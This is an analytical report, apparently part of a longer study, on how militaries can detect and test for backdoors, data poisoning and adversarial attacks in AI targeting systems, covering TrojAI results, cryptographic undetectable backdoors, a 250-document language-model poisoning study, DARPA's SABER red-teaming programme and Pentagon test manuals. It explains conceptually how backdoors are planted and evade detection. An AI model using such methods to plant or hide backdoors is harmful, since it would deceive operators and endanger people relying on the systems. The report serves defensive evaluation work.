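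The rate of one in ten million is an assumption, and the attacker has considerable control over it because he chooses the trigger. A yellow square would be a poor trigger for a street camera, since yellow notes and signs are common enough to set off the backdoor by accident. In the field, the attacker can put the trigger on every vehicle he wants to protect.

Testers could deliberately try possible triggers. A black-and-white patch five pixels square has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible patterns. At 1,000 images a second, a computer could try all of them at one position on one picture in about nine hours. A patch ten pixels square has $2^{100}$ patterns, too many for any computer to try. Finding larger triggers therefore takes a guided search.

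### When the place is the trigger

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research proposals, gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the data store that an army uses to retrain its models. The attacker alters the data so that the retrained model does worse in one environment, "while still performing well on test ranges". The example illustrates what researchers might propose, and DARPA reports no case of it.

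If a model has been poisoned to fail in an environment that no test range resembles, more test images from those ranges won't reveal the fault. Testers who go to such an environment can find the fault quickly. If the model detects 95 per cent of vehicles elsewhere but 50 per cent in snowy forest, twenty trials in the forest would produce about ten misses instead of one. A buyer can therefore guard against this kind of poisoning, though not against a backdoor triggered by a sticker, by testing in many places, including some that the supplier does not know about.

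The example also shows a drawback of frequent retraining, which looked like the best answer to new disguises such as tyres on bombers. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data. If tampering had a 1 per cent chance of success each time, an army that retrained its model weekly would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one poisoned version in a year. The 1 per cent is invented, and the true figure depends on how well the army protects its data.

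### What a theorem says about detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. The exact result depends on how much the tester can see.

An attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. A tester has no feasible way to find it by submitting inputs and seeing the answers, without looking inside the model. A signature is a string of digits that the owner of a secret key can produce to match a given message. Anyone can check the match with a public formula, but producing a matching signature without the key would take an impossible amount of computing. The backdoored classifier treats one part of the input as a message and the fine detail of another part as its signature. If the two match, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise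 it gives the same answer as the original classifier.

The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. As long as the signature scheme is secure, neither random sampling nor guided search will find the backdoor. The attacker, who has the key, can turn any input into a trigger by changing it slightly. Someone who has seen several triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

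A tester who has the whole model might notice a signature check inside it. For testers with this access, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a narrower result about two simple kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and networks with a single hidden layer. Training either kind requires random numbers. The attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in how he draws those numbers. No efficient method can then tell his model from an honest one, even given its parameters and training data. The proof for the Fourier model assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the network assumes that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random graph.

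Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their result for a tester with full access is narrower and does not cover the deep networks used to recognise vehicles. They leave open whether attackers can hide backdoors equally well in models trained by other popular methods. The signature backdoor would also be awkward to use on a battlefield because it depends on exact digits in the input. An enemy who can only paint his vehicle has little control over the last digit of each pixel value in a drone's camera image. Someone who could feed image files into an army's analysis software could use the backdoor more easily.

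Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that cryptographic secrecy does not extend to backdoors planted only through the labels of training data. If an attacker's labelled examples can teach a model a rule for recognising a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. However, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and a buyer running an acceptance test has none. The result applies to learning the trigger rule from examples, not to detecting that a backdoor exists.

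### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can stop a backdoor from working may not need to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible without access to the model's code or parameters. Their techniques draw on random self-reducibility, in which one can work out the right answer for one input from the right answers for other, randomly chosen inputs.

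A simple illustration is a quantity that obeys the rule $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$. Instead of asking the model about $x$, the owner draws a random $r$, asks about $x+r$ and $r$, and calculates

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

If he draws $r$ uniformly from all possible inputs, each question looks random on its own, whatever trigger the attacker has hidden in $x$. A model that is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of random inputs then gives a wrong result at most $2\epsilon$ of the time. The defence works only if the true answers obey such a rule, which depends on the task, not on the supplier. Deciding whether a picture shows a tank has no obvious rule of this kind.

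Adding noise to the input is a more general defence. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it in 2022, using a method similar to the randomised smoothing of Cohen and colleagues. The model's owner must know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. The cardboard box, or even a small sticker, alters a picture by far more than the largest change covered by Cohen's results.

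### Six years of hunting for backdoors

Cruder backdoors may still be detectable. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers led by NIST built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models included road-sign classifiers, object detectors, malware filters, game-playing agents and language models.

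In each round of the programme, research teams practised on a set of models and then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The software had to estimate the probability that each model contained a backdoor.

Some triggers were subtler than stickers. In one simulation, a wheeled vehicle learned to drive to a target and avoid an obstacle while other vehicles moved nearby. When the other vehicles took up certain positions around it, such as on its flanks, the trained vehicle drove at the obstacle instead. An enemy could produce this kind of trigger without touching the sensor, and it would look like ordinary traffic to a human observer.

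The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models, and it needs similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion, which Reese and colleagues call arguably the most successful approach, searches for an input change that behaves like a trigger. For images, one can look for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, which says how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, by solving

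$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big((1-m)\,x + m\,t,\; y\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the pattern makes the model give answer $y$ for many different pictures. The second penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The tester repeats the search for every possible answer. If a tiny patch produces "speed limit" but every other answer requires a large one, the tester has reason to suspect a backdoor.

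### How well the detectors worked

Reese and colleagues mostly report a score called AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. One method reached 0.99 on models that filter malicious PDF files. On models that filter Android apps, an existing method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger.

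In one round of tests on language models, where backdoors had to work more than 95 per cent of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. An attacker might accept a less reliable trigger, because a sticker that hides a tank half the time is still useful. But less reliable backdoors aren't always much harder to detect. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, the same change typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

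The perfect scores also come from tests on only 12 hidden models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, the zero-failure rule would support a detection rate of just 61 per cent.

Detectors built for one round often did badly on models from another, even when both rounds used image classifiers. Some detectors were very sensitive to details of how the testers had trained the models, such as the learning rate. A buyer who wanted a detector for a missile seeker would therefore probably need to develop it on many similar seeker models, some with backdoors. NIST supplied at least 1,000 practice models in each of the first four image rounds, and few armies could supply that many for each weapon.

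False alarms were a persistent problem because training without sabotage also produces weaknesses that resemble backdoors. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. The computed patches that hid aircraft from a detector with no backdoor exploited weaknesses of this kind. A buyer should want these weaknesses repaired whether or not anyone planted them, but they make it harder to tell a careless supplier from a saboteur.

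False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors, 90 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If only one model in 1,000 offered to an army has a backdoor, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.1} \approx 0.009$$

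If the probability of a backdoor were one in 1,000 before testing, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and a clean result would lower that probability to about one in 9,000. The detector is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it cannot justify rejecting a supplier.

### Repairing a suspect model

TrojAI's later rounds tested ways of removing backdoors. On a set of image classifiers, the trigger still worked 24 per cent of the time after simple pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights. Pruning also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures to 71 per cent for backdoored models and 51 per cent for clean ones, so pruning every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones. A more elaborate method, which corrects the network's internal signals as it runs, cut the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or above,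 but its designers had trained it on examples of backdoored networks and their triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender cannot be sure that nothing is left.

Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored American road-sign network and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. It scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than a network adapted from a clean American one. On signs carrying the trigger, it scored 61.6 per cent, against 70.2 per cent for the clean network. When the researchers amplified the trigger's neurons twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 68.3 per cent on ordinary signs and 45.1 per cent on signs with the trigger. Retraining only the last layers is a weak defence because it leaves the early layers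 as the attacker trained them. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can build signature backdoors that survive the usual kind of further training.

Training a new model from scratch removes anything hidden in the old model's parameters, but it costs far more and helps only if the new training data are clean.

### Records of data and training

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor by testing can ask where the model came from. Provenance records show who collected each batch of data, who labelled it and who has handled the model since. A digital fingerprint of a file shows whether anyone has changed the file since the fingerprint was taken, but not whether it was clean then. Records narrow down who could have tampered with a model, but they cannot rule out tampering by a dishonest employee with legitimate access.

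Checking the training data itself is difficult because an attacker may need to alter very little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this on 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained the models on text in which they had hidden documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

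The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their training text. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one. Sampling the training data therefore has the same problem as sampling test images.

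These results concern language models and a simple kind of misbehaviour, so the figure of 250 may not apply to pictures used to train a vehicle detector. Military image collections are also much smaller. If a collection of a million pictures did contain 250 poisoned ones, an auditor would need to check only about 12,000 at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The auditor would also have to recognise it, which is hard in clean-label poisoning because every picture has its correct label and none looks suspicious. Many models are also built from a public model, trained on public data that Reese and colleagues consider impractical for any single organisation to check fully.

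A buyer can also prevent some backdoors by controlling the training. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in random numbers would fail if the buyer supplied those numbers, or if several organisations generated them together and at least one was honest. The supplier would also have to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Such proofs are possible in principle but take considerably more computing than the training. They would not protect a buyer who relies on the supplier to design the program, and even a sound program will learn a backdoor from poisoned data. The buyer therefore needs evidence about both the data and the training.

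The buyer could also get models from two suppliers who share neither data nor a starting model, and run both on the same images. A trigger planted in one model would probably not affect the other, so the two would disagree about a vehicle marked with the trigger. Models without backdoors also disagree, so someone would have to examine the disagreements. This test would not detect an enemy who had infiltrated both suppliers.

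The researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments themselves, so the results don't show how often enemies try to plant them. Reese and colleagues also describe incidents involving insiders at technology companies, but many of these look like theft of secrets, not sabotage of models. A backdoor used in war would be hard to recognise, because a drone that ignores a marked tank looks like a drone that has missed one by mistake. An army would have to keep the footage and notice that the missed tanks had something in common. Kaneko's result implies that, with enough footage, it could work out a trigger planted through labels. The enemy therefore has a reason to use the trigger rarely, and perhaps to save it for an important attack, as Britain saved chaff for Hamburg.

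## DARPA's SABER programme and the cost of an attack

The researchers who computed patches and planted backdoors usually had the model's parameters and full control of its inputs. DARPA treats their results as an upper bound on what an enemy could do in the field, and nobody knows how close a real attack would come to it. In March 2025 DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme to build a red team that attacks self-driving vehicles and drones outdoors. The programme also scores each attack by the time and money it takes, which ordinary acceptance tests do not measure.

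### Two exercises of nine months

After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a ground vehicle and then nine months attacking small helicopter-type drones. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. Contractors build the tools for the attacks, and a government team carries them out and measures the damage. The vehicles and drones are on loan from other research projects.

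The ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to a set point, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second exercise, the team tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar, while the drones will have cameras and perhaps thermal sensors. The red team can print patches, interfere with sensors by radio or light, break into the computers that store training data, or combine these methods. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who runs SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data stores and communication links around it.

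Every attack has to work through the AI. The team may break into the vehicle's computer to copy or alter the model, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the research focused on attacks against AI, but it also means SABER will not find the cheapest way to stop the vehicle, which might be a physical obstacle such as a ditch.

Under DARPA's call for proposals, the team will start without passwords or model parameters. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) is less strict. It tells bidders that the team will get general information about each system and that the experiments will include several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means that the team cannot even query the model. Comparing results across these levels could show how much secrecy helps.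 If the team needed 60 days to defeat the vehicle without the model's parameters and 10 days with them, secrecy would delay a team of that skill by 50 days, unless the enemy captured a vehicle and got the parameters from it.

No results were public by early October 2026. DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but its award notice for one contractor, BAE Systems, gives a date of 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $4.7 million contract for Lockheed Martin later that month, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. If the 24 months began in February, the first experiment was due in June 2026 and the ground-vehicle exercise will end in February 2027. The results may stay secret even then, because contractors need DARPA's approval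 to publish and only people with security clearances can attend the exercises.

### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA's slides for bidders give this formula for the red team's effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{w_P P + w_T T + w_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 8 under attack has a $P$ of 0.4. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The weights $w_P$, $w_T$ and $w_C$ add up to 1 and express how much each quantity matters in the exercise. DARPA has not published the weights. The table uses 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

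| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.67 |
| Same harm in half the time | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 3.20 |
| More harm in the original time | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.20 |
| Vehicle stopped, at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Halving the preparation time raises $R$ by 20 per cent without slowing the vehicle any further. With these weights, an attacker who does nothing scores the same as one who stops the vehicle completely but uses the maximum allowed time and cost.

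DARPA wants $R$ to exceed its level in the first experiment by 10 per cent in the second, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. Starting from 2.67, the red team could reach the last target just by cutting its time to a seventh. Saving that time would be progress for an attacker, because a disguise that soldiers can prepare in an hour may be more useful than a better one that takes a week. But a buyer who saw only the 40 per cent increase could not tell whether the vehicle had become easier to stop or quicker to attack. DARPA says it designed the formula to reveal trade-offs between harm, time and cost, which is a good reason to publish all three figures next to $R$.

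The score also depends on the maximum time and cost, which DARPA will set after the first experiment of each exercise. Doubling both limits would raise the score of the first attack in the table from 2.67 to 3.48 without any change to the attack. Scores from the two exercises are therefore comparable only if the limits and weights have the same meaning in both.

Average speed is an incomplete measure of harm. When Sato and colleagues hid an inflatable car from a small self-driving vehicle, the vehicle kept driving and hit it. An attack like that leaves $P$ at 1 until the moment of impact. The formula also omits stealth, which DARPA plans to experiment with. Stealth matters in war because the owner can't start repairing a weakness until they notice that something is wrong.

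A week may also allow too few runs for a precise score. Suppose drones complete 16 of 20 missions normally and 8 of 20 under attack. $P$ is then 0.5, with an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89. With the time and cost of the first attack in the table, that interval puts $R$ between 1.6 and 3.2, so a measured improvement of 40 per cent might be due to chance.

DARPA wants to test whether a red team with the new tools assesses systems better than one without them. The government team will use only existing tools in the first experiment and add the contractors' tools in the later ones. By then it will also have had months of practice against the same vehicle, and practice alone might raise $R$. A second team that used only the existing tools throughout would help to separate the effect of the new tools from that of practice.

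### Two errors in the slides

$1/R$ is the weighted sum $w_P P + w_T T + w_C C$, which falls as attacks become more harmful, faster or cheaper. It is therefore better understood as a measure of resistance, although the slides call it "a proxy measure for operational security risk". In the table it drops from 0.375 to 0.3125 when the attack takes half the time, even though the owner of the vehicle is in more danger. $R$ does move in the same direction as risk, but it leaves out two things that risk also depends on: how likely an enemy is to attack and what the owner loses if the attack succeeds.

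The definition of $P$ for drones has a similar problem. The slides define $P$ as $N$ divided by $B$. A note describes $N$ as performance under attack, but the table for the drone exercise gives $N$ as the mission *failure* rate and $B$ as the success rate. Suppose drones normally complete 80 per cent of their missions and an attack cuts this to 20 per cent. The note's definition gives a $P$ of 20/80, or 0.25, but the table's gives 80/80, or 1, which is the value for an attack that did no harm. If every drone failed, the table's definition would give 1.25, although $P$ should never exceed 1. The call for proposals, published the same day, defines $P$ as performance under attack divided by performance without an attack, which is almost certainly what DARPA intends.

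### Effort in place of time

The idea of measuring security by the cost of an attack is more than thirty years old. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a measure of security modelled on reliability. They complained that existing security ratings reflected, at best, how many safeguards the designers had put in, and they wanted to know instead how often someone would break in.

Engineers usually express reliability against time in use, because accidental failures turn up as people use a system. Time is a poor yardstick for security, since a system that nobody attacks for a year has shown nothing. The researchers therefore considered counting the attacker's effort instead. If break-ins happened at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per day of an attacker's work, the probability that a system survived $u$ days of work would be

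$$\exp(-\lambda u)$$

which is the standard formula for equipment that fails at a constant rate. A rate of one break-in per 50 days of work would give a 55 per cent chance of surviving 30 days.

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues tested whether such data could be collected by having people attack a real computer system, in a pilot experiment reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, in *On measurement of operational security*, describe the experiment as a test of feasibility. A 1995 chapter by Littlewood and colleagues covers two experiments on how to measure the attacker's effort and reward. SABER's formula contains rough versions of both, with $T$ and $C$ for effort and $P$ for what the attacker achieves.

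Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson of Chalmers University in Sweden then used data from these and similar experiments to describe how attackers work. For *Security intrusion process* (1997), they invited undergraduates to attack a network of computers and continuously recorded what the students did. They suggest that an attack has three phases, which they call learning, standard attack and innovative attack. They expect few successes during the learning phase, when a break-in is mostly luck. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) presents the same hypothesis.

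If they are right, the rate of break-ins is not constant, and a short test can mislead a buyer. Suppose a red team needs three weeks to learn how an unfamiliar vehicle works, and the buyer pays for two. The team will probably find nothing, and its report will look like one on a very secure vehicle. SABER's schedule reduces this problem by giving the team months between experiments. The first experiment may still fall in the learning phase, however, and because it sets the baseline for all the targets, a low result would make the later targets easier to reach.

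The students' results are only a rough guide to attacks on weapons. An undergraduate can try a password again a minute later, but a team attacking a vehicle may have to print a new sheet, carry it into a field and wait for the same light. The team may therefore make far fewer attempts in the same number of days.

### What a discovery curve predicts

A red team can plot the number of different weaknesses it has found against the effort it has put in. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, because the team finds the easy weaknesses first.

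Suppose the system has a fixed set of weaknesses and the team comes across weakness $i$ at random, at a rate of $\lambda_i$ per day. After $u$ days, the expected number of different weaknesses found is

$$F(u) = \sum_i \big(1-\exp(-\lambda_i u)\big)$$

The slope of this curve is the rate at which the team can expect to find new ones:

$$F'(u) = \sum_i \lambda_i \exp(-\lambda_i u)$$

Nobody knows the individual rates, but the team can estimate the slope without them if it records every time it finds a weakness again. The expected number of weaknesses found exactly once is $\sum_i \lambda_i u \exp(-\lambda_i u)$, which is $u$ times the slope, so dividing the number found exactly once by the number of days estimates the rate of new discoveries. If a team has found 12 weaknesses in 40 days, four of them only once, it can expect a new one about every ten days. If it has found all 12 many times,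 more work of the same kind will probably find little that is new.

This helps a buyer decide whether to pay for another month, but it predicts only what the same team will find if it keeps working the same way. Suppose a detector has ten weaknesses, each of which the team finds at a rate of 0.05 a day, and an eleventh that it finds at 0.001 a day because it needs a method the team rarely uses. After 100 days the team will have found nearly all of the ten but will have only a 10 per cent chance of having found the eleventh, and the curve will be almost flat. An enemy who specialises in the neglected method might find the eleventh at 0.05 a day, which gives him a 95 per cent chance of finding it within 60 days. Tramèr and colleagues met a similar misleading plateau with one image defence, which resisted their attacks until they changed their method.

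The model also assumes that the system does not change. If its owner retrains it partway through testing, some weaknesses disappear and others may appear, so the team has to start a new curve.

### Why a price cannot settle acceptance

A buyer might want a rule such as "no attack costing less than $1 million may stop the vehicle". If a red team stops the vehicle for less, it has proved that the vehicle breaks the rule. If every successful attack it finds costs more, that doesn't prove the vehicle meets the rule, because the team may have missed a cheaper one.

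The cost of an attack also depends on who is attacking. A specialist may do in a day what takes a novice a month, and pay is a poor way to adjust for the difference. For example, a conscript might notice at almost no cost that a detector ignores people under boxes, a weakness that an expensive team of specialists in image attacks might never test for.

Copying lowers the price further. If finding an attack costs $D$, using it once costs $v$, and an army uses it $n$ times, each use costs

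$$\frac{D}{n} + v$$

Suppose an army spends $500,000 to find a pattern that hides a vehicle, and $20 to print a sheet for each vehicle. Hiding one vehicle costs $500,020, but hiding 10,000 costs an average of $70 each. The ring trick that beat KataGo was likewise hard to find but easy for human players to copy. DARPA's call for proposals includes the time and cost to "generate and deliver" an attack, while its slides mention only generating it. Separate figures for discovery and delivery would let a buyer work out the cost of an attack whether it is used once or on every vehicle at the front.

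Finding attacks is also likely to get easier as software does more of the searching. One of SABER's goals is an automated agent that takes information about a system and recommends which attacks to try on it. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, describes OpenSBT, free software that searches simulated traffic for situations in which an automatic emergency brake fails. The paper proposes using the same kind of search to find jamming or spoofing that defeats a drone's navigation or target recognition, but it gives no results for a weapon. An enemy could also use the software, but would need a good simulation of the weapon, which the weapon's maker probably already has.

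Software can lower only part of the cost of attacking a sensor. Suppose an attack costs $900,000 in computer search and $100,000 in captured equipment and outdoor trials. If the search cost halves every year and the other costs stay the same, the attack will cost about $128,000 after five years. A $1 million attack carried out entirely by computer would fall to about $31,000. The yearly halving is an assumption, but the example shows why a buyer should not rely for long on an attack cost measured when the system was accepted, and why figures for attacks on ordinary software are a poor guide to how fast attacks on sensors will become cheaper.

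### Comparing designs and repairs

The effort needed to defeat a system is more useful for comparing systems than for certifying one. Suppose a red team with equal access to two detectors needs five days to defeat the first and 50 to defeat the second. A more skilled team might need one day and ten. The absolute figures change, but the second detector still takes ten times as long to defeat, and a buyer might not have learned that from the detectors' scores on ordinary pictures.

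The ranking can still be wrong. A team that knows only printed patches may rank a detector too highly if it is easy to fool with heat. The order of the tests also matters, because the team learns from the first system and may defeat the second faster. Having two teams test the systems in opposite orders would reduce this bias. If the teams also specialised in different kinds of attack, the buyer would see whether the ranking depends on the kind of attack used.

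A repair is worth more if it makes the next successful attack more expensive, as the repairs to KataGo did. An enemy with limited money might then give up or turn to another weapon. To measure the increase, the buyer should give the red team the repaired system and record how long the team takes to find a new attack.

SABER will not measure this directly, because it covers only attack, not defence. DARPA will, however, share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. If they repair the vehicles between experiments, a change in $R$ will reflect both their repairs and the red team's progress. A buyer who wants to measure the effect of the repairs alone should keep the red team and its tools the same and change only the vehicle.

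The time a red team takes to find a new attack also helps armies estimate the countermeasure cycle. They know roughly how long their own repairs take but can only guess how long the enemy will need to defeat the repaired system. If a red team needs 30 days to defeat each new version and repairs take ten days, the system would work three quarters of the time against an equally capable enemy and half the time against one three times as fast.

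DARPA hopes to pass SABER's methods to DOT&E and US Cyber Command, among others. Their testers could apply these methods to successive versions of a weapon to see whether it becomes harder or easier to defeat.

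## What defence test rules require

DARPA hopes the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, will adopt SABER's methods. DOT&E has had rules on attacking AI systems during tests since December 2024, and other Pentagon offices have added more. Manuals and directives bind the armed services and the officials who run weapons programmes, while guidebooks only advise them. The manuals require testers to attack AI systems, but they set no minimum effort for the attack and no rule for weighing a successful attack against a good score on sampled inputs.

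### Test data and attacks in Manual 5000.101

The most specific American rules are in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual governs operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a system in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests. Live-fire tests originally involved shooting at vehicles to learn whether they and their crews would survive, and the Pentagon now extends them to cyberattacks, attacks by radio and attacks on AI.

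The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. DOT&E plans to update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. For now, it would cover a person detector like the one the Marines beat, but not a system that learned as KataGo did. The exclusion matters more as the Pentagon adopts newer systems. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief described a network of "AI agents" to give commanders faster information. Such software usually relies on generative AI.

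For the systems it does cover, the manual requires four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, independent set to themselves. It must represent operational conditions and contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

Withholding this data stops a developer from fitting the model to the test. But the score depends on the proportion of unfamiliar examples, which the manual does not specify. Suppose a detector makes errors on 1 per cent of familiar images and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is 3.9 per cent on a test of 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar images, and 15.5 per cent on a test with 500 of each. A buyer therefore needs the two rates separately. Even then, the rate for unfamiliar images comes from the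 testers' sample, while an enemy would look for the image most likely to cause an error.

Whether a test must include attacks depends on the type of test. Tests of the model alone "may include" its performance under adversarial attack, but live-fire tests of the system must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction".

The glossary makes this list weaker than it looks. Its definition of evasion is broad enough to cover a cardboard box as well as a computed patch, but it defines interrogation as questioning an AI system to get information, which is what ordinary users do. It defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques", which describes using AI, not attacking it. Security researchers normally use "extraction" to mean copying a model or recovering its training data by sending it many queries. The glossary does not define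 counter-AI techniques. Testers will presumably follow the usual meanings, but a supplier who wanted an easy test could argue for the glossary's literal wording.

Poisoning is also hard to include in a test of a finished weapon, because the attack happens during training. Testers could tamper with a copy of the training data and train a second model on it, or add altered data to the next update. Either test would show whether an enemy could poison the system, but not whether one already had.

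### No pass mark, budget or weighting

Manual 5000.101 leaves it to each programme's requirements to set how well its system must perform. This is reasonable, since a mine detector and a maintenance planner need different levels of reliability. But the manual does not require a programme to say how well its system must perform under attack, so a weapon could have a precise performance requirement for ordinary inputs and none for hostile ones.

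The manual also does not specify how much effort the attacker should make. Suppose a detector has a weakness that a red team finds at a rate of 0.05 a day. A team has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it in one day and a 95 per cent chance in 60 days. Teams working for either period would meet the manual's requirement to include evasion in the test, and both may report that their attacks failed.

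The manual also doesn't tell a buyer how to weigh the results. Suppose a detector finds 97 per cent of vehicles in the independent data, but a red team can hide any vehicle from it after two days' work. Under DOT&E's rules, the evaluation would include both facts. A buyer could then accept the detector because its average is good, or reject it because hiding a vehicle takes so little work, without breaking a rule either way.

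Other parts of the manual would help a serious red team. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers also help draft the contracts through which the government gets the model's trained parameters. Testers can use these to design adaptive attacks.

The manual also requires a plan for testing after the system enters service, including criteria that trigger new tests. It lists a "rapidly changing threat environment" among the reasons to re-evaluate a system. Sensible triggers for Excalibur would have been a sharp fall in confirmed hits or the arrival of a new Russian jammer. The manual lets each programme choose its triggers, and a programme that listed only changes to its own software would miss both.

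### Jammers, hackers and disguises

Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), took effect on the same day and covers weapons with or without AI. Operational testers must represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". "Validated" presumably means that intelligence specialists have confirmed the threat. That works well for a known jammer, but intelligence files are unlikely to include a tactic like a Marine carrying a fir tree. The manual partly makes up for this by letting planners consider families of threats when they lack details of a particular one.

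For jamming, the manual comes close to requiring a measure of the attacker's effort. Testers must report the jam-to-signal ratio, which is the strength of the jamming relative to the real signal, and how long the jamming takes to do harm. A commander can turn that ratio into a distance. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver that tolerates ten decibels more jamming forces the same jammer to come

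$$\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$$

times closer. DOT&E's published summary of the 2014 Excalibur test gave no such figure.

In cyber tests, testers must report the time they spent at the keyboard on every activity, whether or not it succeeded. A buyer needs these records to plot a discovery curve and estimate how soon the same team would find another weakness. But the requirement applies to cyber tests. For AI, the instruction in a table of examples is only to "consider" attacks such as data poisoning. A team that spent three weeks designing disguises for tanks could report its hours this way but would not have to.

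Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February 2026. It covers cyber tests during development, when repairs are cheapest, and applies even to early prototypes. Testers must be independent of the developers. They may not drop a component from the test plan, or otherwise change the plan, on the grounds that they know the component will fail. This rule is useful because programme managers under pressure have a reason to postpone a test they expect to fail.

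Under the February 2026 manual, the test team also recommends whether to accept a product that has vulnerabilities or return it to the supplier, and the programme manager decides. Contracts should make the supplier responsible for repairs if the government rejects the product. But the manual sets no general level of vulnerability at which the team must recommend rejection.

Under the same manual, testers doing a type of test called threat hunting may look for hidden triggers by fuzzing, which means feeding a system large numbers of random or unexpected inputs. Fuzzing can expose crude sabotage in ordinary software, but it is unlikely to find a backdoor in an image model because there are far too many possible triggers to try.

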